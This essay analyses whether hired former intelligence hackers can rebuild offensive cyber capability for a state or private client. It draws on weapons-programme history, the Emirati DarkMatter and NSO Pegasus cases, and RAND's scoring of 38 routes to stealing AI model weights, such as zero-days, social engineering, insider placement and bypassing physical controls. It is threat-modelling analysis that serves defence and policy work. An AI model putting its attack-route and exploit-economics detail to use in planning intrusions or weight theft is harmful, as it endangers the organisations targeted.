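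The best-documented cases of experts struggling to repeat their work elsewhere come from biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Researchers have interviewed many of the people who worked in them, which is seldom possible with state hackers. Hacking differs from weapons building in ways that make it easier to repeat the work elsewhere, so the comparison fits some parts of a hacking operation better than others.

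### What held back the Soviet biological weapons programme

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied the US and Soviet biological weapons programmes and several smaller ones. She found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon. Success also depended on a programme's structure and management, how it organised its work, and its scientists' social environment. Her 2014 book expands the study and adds some outside conditions, including foreign help, money and the priority that political leaders give the work (reviewed, alongside her reply, in Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*).

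In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector, an institute in the Soviet bioweapons programme that the government founded in the 1970s and staffed with leading virologists. Experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them, but they still needed about five years to learn the new work. Veterans of the American programme, who had started with nobody to teach them, told her they had needed about two decades. These are rough recollections, and the two groups may have had different standards in mind. But if they are anywhere near right, experienced teachers saved Vector many years, which is a good reason to hire veterans, though not to expect quick results.

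The Soviet programme wasted much of this expertise. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility and interfered in scientific questions. Secrecy and the division of projects among many teams kept scientists from learning from each other. Staff concentrated on following procedures, and some faked their results. A few directors protected good work, but their advances rarely spread to other institutes. By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite a 20-year head start. It then spent two decades and enormous sums on genetically engineered weapons without producing one.

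The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the book's reviewers, asks how such a badly run programme accomplished anything. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because Soviet scientists could avoid Moscow's attention while Iraqi scientists could not avoid Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, replying that South Africa's programme was free of political interference and its director used that freedom to enrich himself. These few programmes differed in too many ways to settle the argument.

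Hymans is more persuasive about what counts as failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only weapons that can cause mass casualties, so by her standard South Africa's programme failed. Hymans points out that its main task was to produce assassination weapons, and it did. A private client who wants one company's files also has a limited goal, and might reach it with an organisation that could never run a national programme.

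Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that secrecy itself damages covert programmes, because their leaders choose loyal people over competent ones. For example, a dentist once ran a South African facility. Secrecy alone can't explain the damage, since the NSA and GCHQ are also secretive and work well. But they are large, lawful employers whose cleared staff can consult many colleagues. A private client hiding a crime has to keep its team small and can't let members ask others for help.

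### When a trained person moves

Someone who has mastered a technique in one place sometimes cannot repeat it elsewhere. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning to prepare a cell extract. He succeeded there but could not do it again in Belgium, possibly because the water was different.

Her other example turned out better. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire that Western scientists thought were made up. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed how to make the measurements. The British scientists could make them too after about a year of practice. The visitor had taught them a trick and shown them that the result was possible, which gave them a reason to keep trying. An agency veteran might do the same for a team that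 is about to give up on a difficult target.

Some knowledge is spread across a team, so no member has all of it. After the Cold War, the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first agreed with this policy, but later concluded that at some institutes it kept dangerous teams together. She would worry more about a team moving abroad together than about the same number of people moving separately.

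Even a complete team can lose expertise by moving. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its biological weapons work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji, according to one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues. Eden draws on research by Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, who argue that an organisation's knowledge lies in the links between its people, tasks and tools. These links have to fit the new setting. Eight former GCHQ operators used to working together may therefore struggle if their new employer divides up the work differently or gives them unfamiliar tools.

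### How Britain and the Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the world could partly lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, later designers would have to reinvent much of what the earlier ones knew.

Two early atomic bomb programmes support the claim that documents are not enough. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had documents and several scientists who had worked on the American bomb. But according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*,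 Britain also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design.

The British case is the closer parallel to hiring former agency staff. However, both countries also had to produce plutonium, a huge job in itself, so the total time is a poor measure of how well the designers' know-how transferred. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a state willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly.

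The returning British scientists could not have known everything learned on the American project. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was first planned to have 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) describes the designs as products of "a complex, differentiated organization" rather than of individuals.

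The history of Los Alamos also shows how valuable one outsider can be. Its physicists were struggling with a problem in fluid dynamics, which they approached too formally and mathematically. Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist, supplied most of the simple insights that helped them understand it. The laboratory also hired an entomologist, because biologists were good at handling very small samples. Taylor and the entomologist could help because Los Alamos already had staff who understood their advice and could act on it.

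### What a hiring state must already have

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to learn from outsiders and use what it learns. Los Alamos had a great deal of it, but Iraq and Libya had very little when they bought centrifuges to enrich uranium. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says equipment in both countries stayed in its delivery crates because nobody knew how to use it or could make the missing parts.

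A state that hires veteran hackers needs local staff who know enough to follow their work. It also needs managers who will accept unwelcome advice, and Uzbekistan's SandCat group may have lacked such managers. Someone also has to explain to political leaders what the team can and cannot do, as General Leslie Groves did for the American atomic bomb project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the US biological weapons programme had nobody in that role, and its projects stopped and started as support came and went.

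The local staff then need regular practice. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that people can lose hacking skills they don't use. Some military cyber commands may operate only in wartime, so they find it hard to train and keep good people. Some countries think a six-week course is enough, while others have concluded that operators need at least a year. The US Army also invests hundreds of times as much in a practice range as many European governments do. Smeets considers close ties between military hackers and intelligence services a good sign, because spying gives the hackers real work in peacetime. A mid-tier state with an active intelligence service therefore has a considerable advantage over one with only a new cyber command.

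Foreign veterans are probably most useful to states with moderate cyber capability. A state with no capable staff can't learn much from them, while a leading power already knows most of what they could teach. A private client usually has no capable staff of its own, but that matters less if it wants only one operation and keeps the veterans until they finish it. It still needs someone who can tell whether they are doing a good job.

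### Why hacking skill may travel better

The Belgian researcher had trouble because materials differed between two laboratories, but software differs much less from place to place. The same version of Windows behaves almost identically in Brussels and New York, and a developer can set up a familiar workspace for a new employer within days.

Hackers can also test their work faster than biologists can. A failed biological experiment may waste weeks or months, but when an exploit fails, the program usually crashes and the developer can try again within minutes, at least on an ordinary computer.

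Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools create new problems, which only an experienced user can recognise and solve. That no longer holds for much of exploit development, since the Anthropic engineers who got an exploit from Mythos Preview overnight didn't need security training to see that it worked. Her argument still applies to staying hidden, because an operator may not learn for months that a defender has noticed something.

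Much hacking skill never depended on an agency. Smeets told Hear This Idea that some of the best hackers taught themselves as children or learned at hacker camps. Skill learned this way is hard to turn into a formal course. An employer may therefore benefit quickly from these hackers' work but still fail to get them to train others.

Small teams can also achieve a lot. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, a group that opposes the country's government, disrupted railway services carrying Russian military supplies towards Ukraine. But Smeets wonders whether such a small group has been able to keep up its early momentum.

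Another article by Smeets, *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, describes four ways in which attackers learn to produce tools more cheaply. They make fewer mistakes as they gain experience, divide the work among specialists using standard methods, reuse older code, and apply lessons from one tool to others. Iranian hackers seem to have improved in this way. Their Shamoon malware wiped 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 despite at least four significant coding errors, and their later malware seems more carefully designed. An experienced foreign developer could probably have found those errors before the attack.

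Smeets calls coding "a highly transferable skill", which is why governments struggle to keep people who can do it. But not all the learning effects he describes favour a small team of former agency staff. Specialisation is easier for a large organisation such as US Cyber Command, which had 133 teams when he wrote. The savings from learning also depend on continuous work, because defenders improve and tools stop working. A client who assembles a team for one job will dissolve it before most of these savings appear.

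### Techniques that spread without any hiring

States and criminals also learn from each other's operations. *The Dangerous Diffusion of Cyber Operations* (Buchanan, 2016) describes a 2013 attack by intruders whom some analysts linked to a state. The intruders used a zero-day in Internet Explorer against visitors to a US Department of Labor web page that staff working on nuclear-related illnesses often read. After defenders discovered the attack, the exploit appeared in kits that anyone could use to test or attack a network. Microsoft released a patch, but many people were slow to install it. Buchanan cites a study that found attackers target effective flaws five times as often once the flaws become public.

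Working methods spread too. Criminals used to break in, take what they could and leave, while states hid in networks for long periods. By 2016 some criminals had begun to stay hidden as well, and according to an industry report that Buchanan quotes, they were copying more advanced attackers.

None of this required anyone to change jobs, so it isn't evidence that hired experts succeed. It reduces what a veteran can charge for, because some of the veteran's knowledge will soon be freely available. A new employer pays for methods that are not yet public and for the judgement to use them well. Buchanan's exceptions are partnerships with telephone companies, physical test beds and trained agents on the ground, most of which stay with the agency when its staff leave.

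### Comparing the parts of an operation

Skill in developing exploits for ordinary computers transfers best to a new employer, because the developer gets quick, clear results and the same products are in use almost everywhere. A developer hired to attack an industrial target like Iran's enrichment plant, however, depends on colleagues and equipment much as a weapons scientist does. Smeets says that before the Stuxnet attack, the United States and Israel built a replica of part of that plant, using centrifuges from Libya, and needed nuclear specialists to get it right.

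How well an operator's judgement transfers is less clear. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that experience with anthrax is little help with plague, and an operator who has used only one agency's tools may face a similar problem. It should be milder, because most office networks use similar products and neglected servers look much the same from one company to the next. But operators get slow and incomplete feedback about whether they have been detected, so they may take a long time to discover that an old habit no longer works.

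Discipline, planning and coordination most resemble the team knowledge in weapons programmes. The Soviet example is relevant here because an employer can hire excellent people and then prevent them from talking to each other.

Some experts have the opposite of Libya's problem, in that they have the skill but not the data to use it on. A former GCHQ analyst who knows how to search intercepted cookies can't use that skill without access to them.

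The goal matters as much as the component. Smeets compares an untargeted attack to smashing the window of any parked car and taking a handbag. A targeted attack is more like taking the bag from one particular car at two in the afternoon while someone is driving it, which requires far more planning. A few skilled people may be enough for an untargeted attack, so studies of large weapons programmes are a poor guide to such operations, though a much better one to a state that wants to attack many chosen targets reliably for years.

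### Evidence that could settle the question

If a state hires ten foreign veterans, their results should improve within months if expertise transfers easily, but should be disappointing for the first year or two, even with plenty of money, if expertise depends heavily on the organisation that produced it. Yuki Chen's quick success at Cyber Kunlun is slight evidence that expertise transfers easily, while Zinuo Han's possibly slower start at OPPO is slight evidence that it depends on the original organisation.

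A state's performance after the veterans leave shows whether they passed on their skills, which is a separate question from whether those skills worked outside their former agency. If performance holds up, local staff have learned from them. If it collapses, the state depended on the veterans, but their skills may still have worked perfectly well there. The United Arab Emirates, which hired former American intelligence staff, is an obvious place to look for either outcome.

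Local staff can keep using tools that the veterans left behind, so a better test is whether they can cope with a major technical change, such as an overhaul of the iPhone's software. Even if they can, the state may have bought an exploit from a vendor or used an AI model to write one. Comparing the state with a similar one that bought the same help but hired no veterans would better separate these explanations. Researchers could also follow the same veterans to two employers, or compare veterans who moved alone with those who brought their team.

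Researchers would struggle to collect this evidence because they mostly see operations that someone has caught. A programme that seems to go quiet after its foreign staff leave may have collapsed, or its local staff may have become better at hiding their work.

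## What happened when former intelligence staff built capability elsewhere?

Former intelligence staff helped build working surveillance programmes in both the United Arab Emirates and Israel. The Emirati case is closer to that of a rich client hiring foreign veterans. However, the Emirates also bought finished spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, so its successes don't show what the veterans could do by themselves. The country also kept relying on foreign specialists, and most of its known victims had ordinary phones.

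DeSombre and colleagues examine both cases pillar by pillar. Their account of the Emirates relies heavily on a Reuters investigation that used former members of the programme as sources. The outline is fairly clear, but many details are missing.

### The Emirates and DarkMatter

The Emirates had limited offensive capability until 2008, when Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism coordinator, helped to create the country's first cyber surveillance agency through his firm, Good Harbor Consulting. From 2010 the Emirates also used other contractors, including the US firm Cyberpoint, which ran Project Raven. The Americans on the project, mostly former intelligence officers, taught Emiratis US espionage methods and helped them spy. In 2016 the government moved the project to DarkMatter, an Emirati company that worked mainly for the state, and several Cyberpoint employees moved with it.

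Emirati officials reportedly described DarkMatter, a local company, as a way around the export controls of the Wassenaar Arrangement. If a Western company could not sell the Emirates a tool, DarkMatter could hire foreigners to build one locally.

This table shows who supplied what, as far as DeSombre and colleagues could establish.

| Pillar | Former US staff | Emirati state and its local staff | Bought or recruited elsewhere |
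|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploits | Search for weaknesses in targets | Money | Exploits from vendors; other foreign researchers |
| Implants | Intrusion software that they wrote or obtained | A chat app that collected users' data | Some of the intrusion software |
| Command and control | Unclear | Unclear | Servers, using Bitcoin and false identities |
| Operational management | Help with monitoring | List of targets; operators who carried out the intrusions | Nothing known |
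| Training | US espionage methods | Trainees | Recruits from Israeli intelligence |

Emiratis carried out the intrusions themselves, but only after the Americans had found a way in and written or bought the software, so the local staff may have been less capable than this suggests. After the move to DarkMatter, Emirati intelligence officers took more control of daily work. Emiratis also ran operations against US citizens without the knowledge of the company's American employees, so by then they could evidently work without American supervision. DeSombre and colleagues don't say whether they were still using exploits, implants and servers that Americans had prepared.

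ToTok, the tool with the widest reach, was a working chat app that gave the Emirati government its users' conversations, locations, contacts and calendars without needing an exploit. Security researchers linked its maker to DarkMatter. The app reached five million downloads on Android before Google removed it. Most of its users were in the Emirates, so it mainly added to the power a state already has at home. It would have been little use for getting the marine engine company's designs unless the right engineer happened to install it.

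DarkMatter also tried to become a certificate authority, one of the few organisations that vouch for the identity of websites and software. This would have let it pass off its own servers as legitimate sites. Mozilla and Google blocked the attempt after Project Raven became public. DarkMatter could hire people who knew how to run a certificate authority, but it still needed browser makers to trust it.

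According to people inside DarkMatter, whenever the press reported on the company, a special team of employees listed people connected with the report as future targets. Former intelligence staff are less useful to a state if their employer keeps diverting them to work against journalists.

It is also unclear how much the Emirates gained from the Americans' skill and how much from US secrets. DeSombre and colleagues report that the FBI was investigating current and former DarkMatter employees over the transfer of classified US surveillance techniques. If employees did transfer them, the Emirates acquired something that law-abiding recruits would not have brought.

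### NSO Group and its customers

NSO employs the specialists and sells its customers Pegasus, a system that takes over a phone and collects what is on it, so the customers don't need to hire intelligence veterans themselves.

Accounts of who founded NSO conflict. DeSombre and colleagues say that former members of Israeli intelligence founded it in 2010. The Intercept (2024) reports that the founders and many employees were veterans of Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit. But NSO's first investor, Eddy Shalev, said that the two main founders, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie, "didn't come from intelligence", and The Wire adds that they served in nontechnical army roles. According to Forbidden Stories, a journalism organisation, the pair knew little about the field and brought in Niv Carmi, a former operative of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The version in which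 Hulio and Lavie came from outside intelligence and brought in Carmi seems more likely, because it is more detailed and comes partly from someone who knew the founders.

If so, NSO is an encouraging example for a private client. Two entrepreneurs without the relevant skills found one experienced insider and then hired many more veterans. But they did it in a country that was already training such people at public expense. After 2001, the United States shared its expanded access to internet traffic with only a few partners. Israel was not one of them, so Unit 8200 had to develop its own access (Israel Hayom, 2021). Israel also allows NSO to export its product and, according to press reports, has sometimes used such exports to improve relations with Gulf states. In 2020 an Israeli court rejected Amnesty International's attempt to have NSO's export licence revoked.

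NSO also became much larger than any team a client is likely to hire. Evidence from WhatsApp's lawsuit showed that NSO's research team had 140 people and a $50 million budget, according to CTech, an Israeli business news site. NSO could afford this because it had about 60 customers in 2019 and revenue of around $250 million in 2018. An executive testified that between 2018 and 2020, European governments paid a standard price of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, The Jerusalem Post reports. Reaching phones abroad cost another $1 million or $2 million. A European customer therefore got the results of research that would cost several times as much to copy, even if it could find 140 suitable people.

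NSO supplies most of what the five pillars cover. It buys some vulnerabilities and finds others itself, though the proportions are unknown. The Record's *Judge rules NSO Group is liable for spyware hacks* reports that executives admitted under oath that the company had developed the exploits it used against WhatsApp users. WhatsApp repeatedly blocked these attacks, but NSO kept finding new ones, even after WhatsApp sued.

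Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) describes the rest, using NSO's internal documents from the same case. An NSO team sets up servers and accounts that should not lead back to the company or its customer, and a network centre monitors customers' systems for faults and signs of exposure. The customer's staff enter a phone number, and the system checks the phone and proposes a general method, though it may not show which exploit it will use. NSO also trains these staff and sends engineers to help them, so they need few technical skills. The customer must house the equipment that stores the data, and some methods require help from the target's phone company, which a state can usually get within its own country.

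NSO sets up separate servers and accounts for each customer so that one customer's exposure does not endanger the rest. This has helped investigators, because an account found on several victims' phones shows that the same customer targeted them all. Separate servers and accounts do not protect an exploit that several customers share, and SandCat's carelessness hurt other governments because they used the same exploits.

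DeSombre and colleagues thought operational management was the pillar NSO was least involved in, since the company says it does not choose targets. Later evidence suggests that NSO does much of the remaining work. WhatsApp's lawyers, citing an NSO executive's testimony, called the customers' role "minimal". WhatsApp had an interest in blaming NSO, but NSO's own documents largely support that description of what customers do after choosing a target.

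### Hired skill or bought tools?

By 2016 the Emirates was using both hired staff and Pegasus. That year Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked Pegasus to an operation against the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati activist. It also described a group it called Stealth Falcon, which emailed Emirati dissidents links that checked their browser and antivirus software before delivering malware. DeSombre and colleagues attribute Stealth Falcon's operations to DarkMatter. Evidence that the Emirates had spied on a dissident in 2016 was therefore not enough to show whether American veterans or Israeli engineers had made the spying possible.

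Stealth Falcon is the better evidence of what the hired staff could do, because nothing suggests it depended on NSO. Its methods were competent but not exceptional. The victim had to follow a link, whereas by 2017 at the latest NSO could infect some iPhones without the owner doing anything. But Citizen Lab could describe only what it found, and DarkMatter may have done better work that nobody noticed.

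The Emirates kept using Pegasus. In 2020, Citizen Lab found that four Pegasus customers had hacked the phones of 36 journalists and staff at the broadcaster Al Jazeera, and it attributed one of the four to the Emirates. By then the Emirates had been receiving expert foreign help for twelve years. Its hired staff may never have learned to attack phones as well as NSO did, or the Emirates, which could afford to pay NSO tens of millions of dollars, may have seen no point in having its own developers repeat the work. The second explanation is at least as plausible, so the continued use of Pegasus is only weak evidence that hiring had failed.

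Even a complete list of the tools used in each operation would not fully separate what the tools contributed from what the veterans did. Pegasus can collect passwords from an executive's phone, but someone has to recognise which of them might open a company server and then use it without attracting attention. An experienced operator could get much more out of the same product than a novice. A state that dismissed its veterans and kept Pegasus might therefore lose their skill in using it, as well as the tools they had written.

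Saudi Arabia, which also bought Pegasus, can be roughly compared with the Emirates. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, assessed both countries' cyber power. According to a summary in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, it found that both used cyber surveillance and could afford to buy foreign services, but neither had world-class strengths in other areas. This similarity is only weak evidence that American veterans did not transform the Emirates, because the institute was judging each country's whole cyber power, including its economy and defences, and a good hacking unit might hardly affect the result. Saudi Arabia may also have had some of the veterans' know-how. In 2019 a Saudi company called Haboob tried to buy zero-days from a journalist, apparently mistaking him or her for a seller, and several of the journalist's sources said the company was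 connected to DarkMatter.

### Independence from foreigners

DeSombre and colleagues present DarkMatter as an example of a common move from dependence on US expertise to independent development. The change freed the Emirates from a US contractor and from American staff who might object to a target, but their evidence doesn't show that the country could manage without foreigners. DarkMatter bought exploits from other vendors. In 2016 it allegedly tried to recruit an Italian security researcher and at least five other foreigners, and it later hired from Israeli as well as US intelligence agencies. The Emirates seems to have replaced one group of foreign specialists with a more varied one, which is still an advantage because no single government could then easily shut the programme down.

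DeSombre and colleagues leave open whether local staff learned enough to replace the foreigners. They don't say how many Americans took part, how many Emiratis learned to write exploits, or how the programme coped with major changes to phone software after its first American staff left. The company's statements don't help, since its founder denied that it did any "offensive hacking".

Pegasus customers are even more dependent. Any update by a phone's maker can disable an exploit, and Amnesty International concludes that the system cannot operate without NSO's continuing involvement. The licence also limits how many people a customer may target and in which countries, and bars most customers from targeting phones in the United States or Israel. Staff who use Pegasus for years may learn how to choose targets and analyse what they collect, but not how to build a replacement.

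A spyware customer may also be sharing its secrets with its supplier. In December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government had collected with Pegasus (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO has rejected such claims for years, and according to its product documents, support staff can see security alerts but not the data. Nobody has yet proved Tusk's claim, but Amnesty International found evidence that another spyware company, Intellexa, could access its customers' systems remotely. Hired veterans can also leak secrets, but their employer can monitor them at work.

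NSO has sustained its own capability for a long time. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) finds with high confidence that someone used Pegasus to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade in 2026. NSO's record is stronger evidence than DarkMatter's that people trained by an agency can do lasting work outside it. But NSO's veterans changed employers within Israel, where Unit 8200 kept training possible successors. A foreign client who hired ten of those veterans would not get that supply of recruits.

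### How well defended were the targets?

Most known targets of Emirati operations were activists and journalists, who presumably had little protection beyond their phones' built-in security. The main possible exception is the British government. Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, wrote in *UK Government Officials Infected with Pegasus* (2022) that his group had seen signs of infections at the prime minister's office and the Foreign Office in 2020 and 2021. He linked the suspected infection at the prime minister's office to a Pegasus customer associated with the Emirates. NSO called the allegations false and said they "could not be related to NSO products for technological and contractual reasons", according to the Taipei Times (2022).

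If Deibert is right, the Emirates reached a target that any intelligence agency would value, but the infected device may not have been hard to get into. Someone in a prime minister's office may carry a fairly ordinary phone, and Deibert thinks the Foreign Office infections could have involved devices abroad with foreign SIM cards. He doesn't report that anyone got from a phone into the government's servers. He also linked the Foreign Office infections to customers associated with the Emirates, India, Cyprus and Jordan. Cyprus and Jordan are not leading cyber powers, so a state could probably get this far with Pegasus alone.

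The public record may make the Emirates' targets look easier than they were. Citizen Lab studies threats to civil society, and Deibert writes that the vast majority of spying between governments falls outside its scope. A foreign ministry that discovered an intrusion might well keep it secret. DeSombre and colleagues say that DarkMatter recruited Americans to spy on neighbours and allies, but give no example of it taking files from a closely monitored network.

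## How far up the scale of attackers can hiring lift a state or a private client?

Hiring can probably lift a mid-tier state to the level of a leading cyber power's everyday operations, but not to the level of its most important ones. A private client with the same staff and money would reach a lower level, because it has no intelligence service, police force or law of its own for the veterans to draw on. RAND's five-step scale of attackers allows a closer estimate, because RAND also asked experts how likely an attacker at each step would be to succeed with each of 38 ways of getting at AI model weights.

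### From ten people to a thousand

RAND labels the steps on its scale by operational capacity, or OC. An OC1 attacker is roughly an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and an OC2 attacker is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. The upper three steps matter most to anyone who hires former agency staff.

| | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Standard operations of leading cyber institutions | Top-priority operations of the most capable institutions |
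| People | Ten experienced security professionals | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |
| Time | Several months | A year | Years |
| Budget for the operation | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Existing infrastructure | Major | Vast | State-level, with access built up over decades |
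| State resources | None | Legal cover, interception of communications and more | Legal cover, interception of communications and more |

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprinted these definitions unchanged, so the scale is still in use.

The gaps in work between levels widen sharply towards the top. If "several months" means six and "years" means three, an OC3 operation takes five person-years of work, an OC4 operation 100, and an OC5 operation 3,000. Thirty hired veterans could do the work of an OC4 operation in a little over three years, but they would need a century for an OC5 operation.

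The OC4 budget comes to $100,000 for each of the 100 people, which in a rich country would cover little more than their pay for the year. That can be enough for an agency that already has its infrastructure and access, but a new employer has to pay for both.

RAND assigns its OC levels to individual operations rather than to countries. The top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A state that puts together everything it needs for one OC4 operation is therefore still far from matching a top power's agency, which can run a hundred of them a year.

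On the scale, expertise, staff, money and infrastructure also rise together. An employer that hires veterans may have people with OC5 experience but the infrastructure of a criminal gang. RAND advises readers to find the step that best fits an attacker and then adjust for the differences. For a hired team, the differences are so large that it is better to examine each route to the weights separately.

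### How experts scored 38 ways to steal a model

RAND sorted its 38 routes, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories. The routes range from exploiting software that a company hasn't updated to seizing a data centre with soldiers. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff of leading AI companies. They suggested scores, commented on drafts and debated the results in workshops. Most gave opinions on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The final scores are therefore what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an arithmetic average. RAND ignored any claim that contradicted the evidence, such as an expert's belief that a route was impossible for a kind of attacker that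 had already used it.

A score of 1 means one operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of succeeding by that route. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means a chance of more than 80 per cent. The target is an average technology company with ordinary security. If a route involves beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the company had it.

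Success here means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. Suppose the weights are on a network with no internet connection, and a team has to trick an employee, extend its access, use a zero-day and then reach the isolated network. If each chance is in the middle of its band and the steps are independent, an OC3 team has a 17 per cent chance of completing all four, an OC4 team 22 per cent and an OC5 team 51 per cent. OC5's advantage over OC4 comes entirely from the last step, which scores 2 at OC3 and OC4 but 4 at OC5. Real attackers would have better chances because they can try something else when a step fails.

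The scores also reflect how willing an attacker is to take risks. Military takeover scores only 2 even at OC5. RAND thinks a state's soldiers would not find it too difficult, but that it would be enormously costly and would probably provoke serious retaliation. A client who cares less about consequences might use some routes more readily than the scores suggest.

Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class. OC3 scores are hard to interpret because that class includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, as well as criminal groups, and RAND doesn't score the two separately. A high OC3 score may sometimes reflect what the researcher could do with legitimate access, which ten hackers working from outside would not have.

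The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about hacking than about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They disagreed particularly about which attackers have large numbers of zero-days. The scores are therefore least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the levels that a hiring state would hope to reach.

### Where skilled people are enough

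OC3 attackers already do well on 13 of the 38 routes, scoring 4 or 5. OC4 attackers score that high on 18 routes, and OC5 attackers on 29. OC3 attackers score 4 for finding and using individual zero-days, and 5 for social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and for extending access once they are inside.

RAND's examples help explain these scores. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other companies, partly by sending employees tailored messages and hijacking phone numbers. Criminals could pay $400 a month to rent a phishing service that defeated two-step logins. The hackers who attacked the Sands casino company entered through a poorly protected test server, obtained a senior engineer's login details and used them to reach the rest of the network.

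On RAND's scores, agency veterans add least where their skills are most obviously relevant. An OC5 operation scores one point higher than an OC3 operation for individual zero-days and no higher for social engineering or extending access, so an employer could get much of this skill from skilled criminals.

But that conclusion depends heavily on the target. The scores stop at 5, so they can't show how much better than "good enough" an attacker is. If a company improves its defences, a criminal group's chance of success might fall from 85 per cent to 20, while an experienced agency team's might fall only to 70. RAND recommends two independent layers of security against OC3, four against OC4 and eight against OC5, which suggests that such differences are real.

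Veterans probably add more on routes that require patience. Companies leave spare copies of sensitive data in unmonitored places, and the score for finding one rises from 3 at OC3 to 5 at OC4. Companies also keep old or unusual ways of logging in that are less secure than the main one. RAND says finding these takes a systematic and meticulous search, but using them is then fairly easy. The score for this route rises from 2 at OC3 to 3 at OC4 and 4 at OC5. Such searching is very close to what Joyce said about the NSA's persistence, and a mid-tier state can give its veterans the time to do it.

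Adding up the scores gives only a rough idea of what hacking skill can achieve, because the routes are not equally useful. Four of RAND's categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, defeating access controls and bypassing them. Their 15 routes total 45 points at OC3, 57 at OC4 and 63 at OC5. An attacker who moves from OC3 to OC4 therefore makes two-thirds of the improvement in ordinary hacking that is possible between OC3 and OC5.

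Most of the gap between a standard operation (OC4) and a top-priority one (OC5) comes from work that hackers don't do. All 38 routes together gain 30 points between OC4 and OC5, and 16 of those points come from the 12 routes that involve physical access or human intelligence.

### Seven routes that criminals can rarely use

Seven routes gain three or more points between OC3 and OC5. The table's first three columns of figures are RAND's scores. The last three are judgements about whether an employer could get the missing ability by hiring hackers, by spending money, or only by having an institution behind it.

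| Route | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Hired hackers | Money | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 | Partly | Mostly | Useful |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 | Partly | At close range | Needed for networks |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 | Mostly | Partly | Useful |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 | No | Partly | Mostly needed |
| Placing job candidates | 1 | 3 | 5 | No | Slowly | Mostly needed |
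| Organisational leverage | 1 | 3 | 5 | No | Mostly | Useful |
| Organisationally approved access | 2 | 3 | 5 | No | By bribery | Needed for legal orders |

**Zero-days at scale.** A client could assemble a large stock of zero-days without state backing, though not quickly. Ten developers who each need six to eighteen months per exploit would produce about 7 to 20 a year without AI. The client could buy the rest. At Crowdfense's prices, 50 exploits against network equipment would earn their sellers $5 million and might cost the final customer $50 million, which is far beyond the budget of an OC4 operation but a small part of an OC5 operation's. A state could get flaws more cheaply with a reporting law like China's. RAND also mentions secretly gaining access to security experts' discussions of unpublished flaws, which a hired team could attempt for a state or a private client.

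**Physical access controls** are the most promising of the seven for hired hackers, because modern locks, cameras and alarms are computers. Researchers at the security company F-Secure found a way to copy hotel master keys, and a group of activists got into hundreds of thousands of cameras made by Verkada. None of these people worked for a state, so a score of 1 at OC3 looks low. The experts may have reasoned that unlocking a door achieves nothing unless someone goes through it. A mid-tier state has officers who could do that, while a private client would have to find someone.

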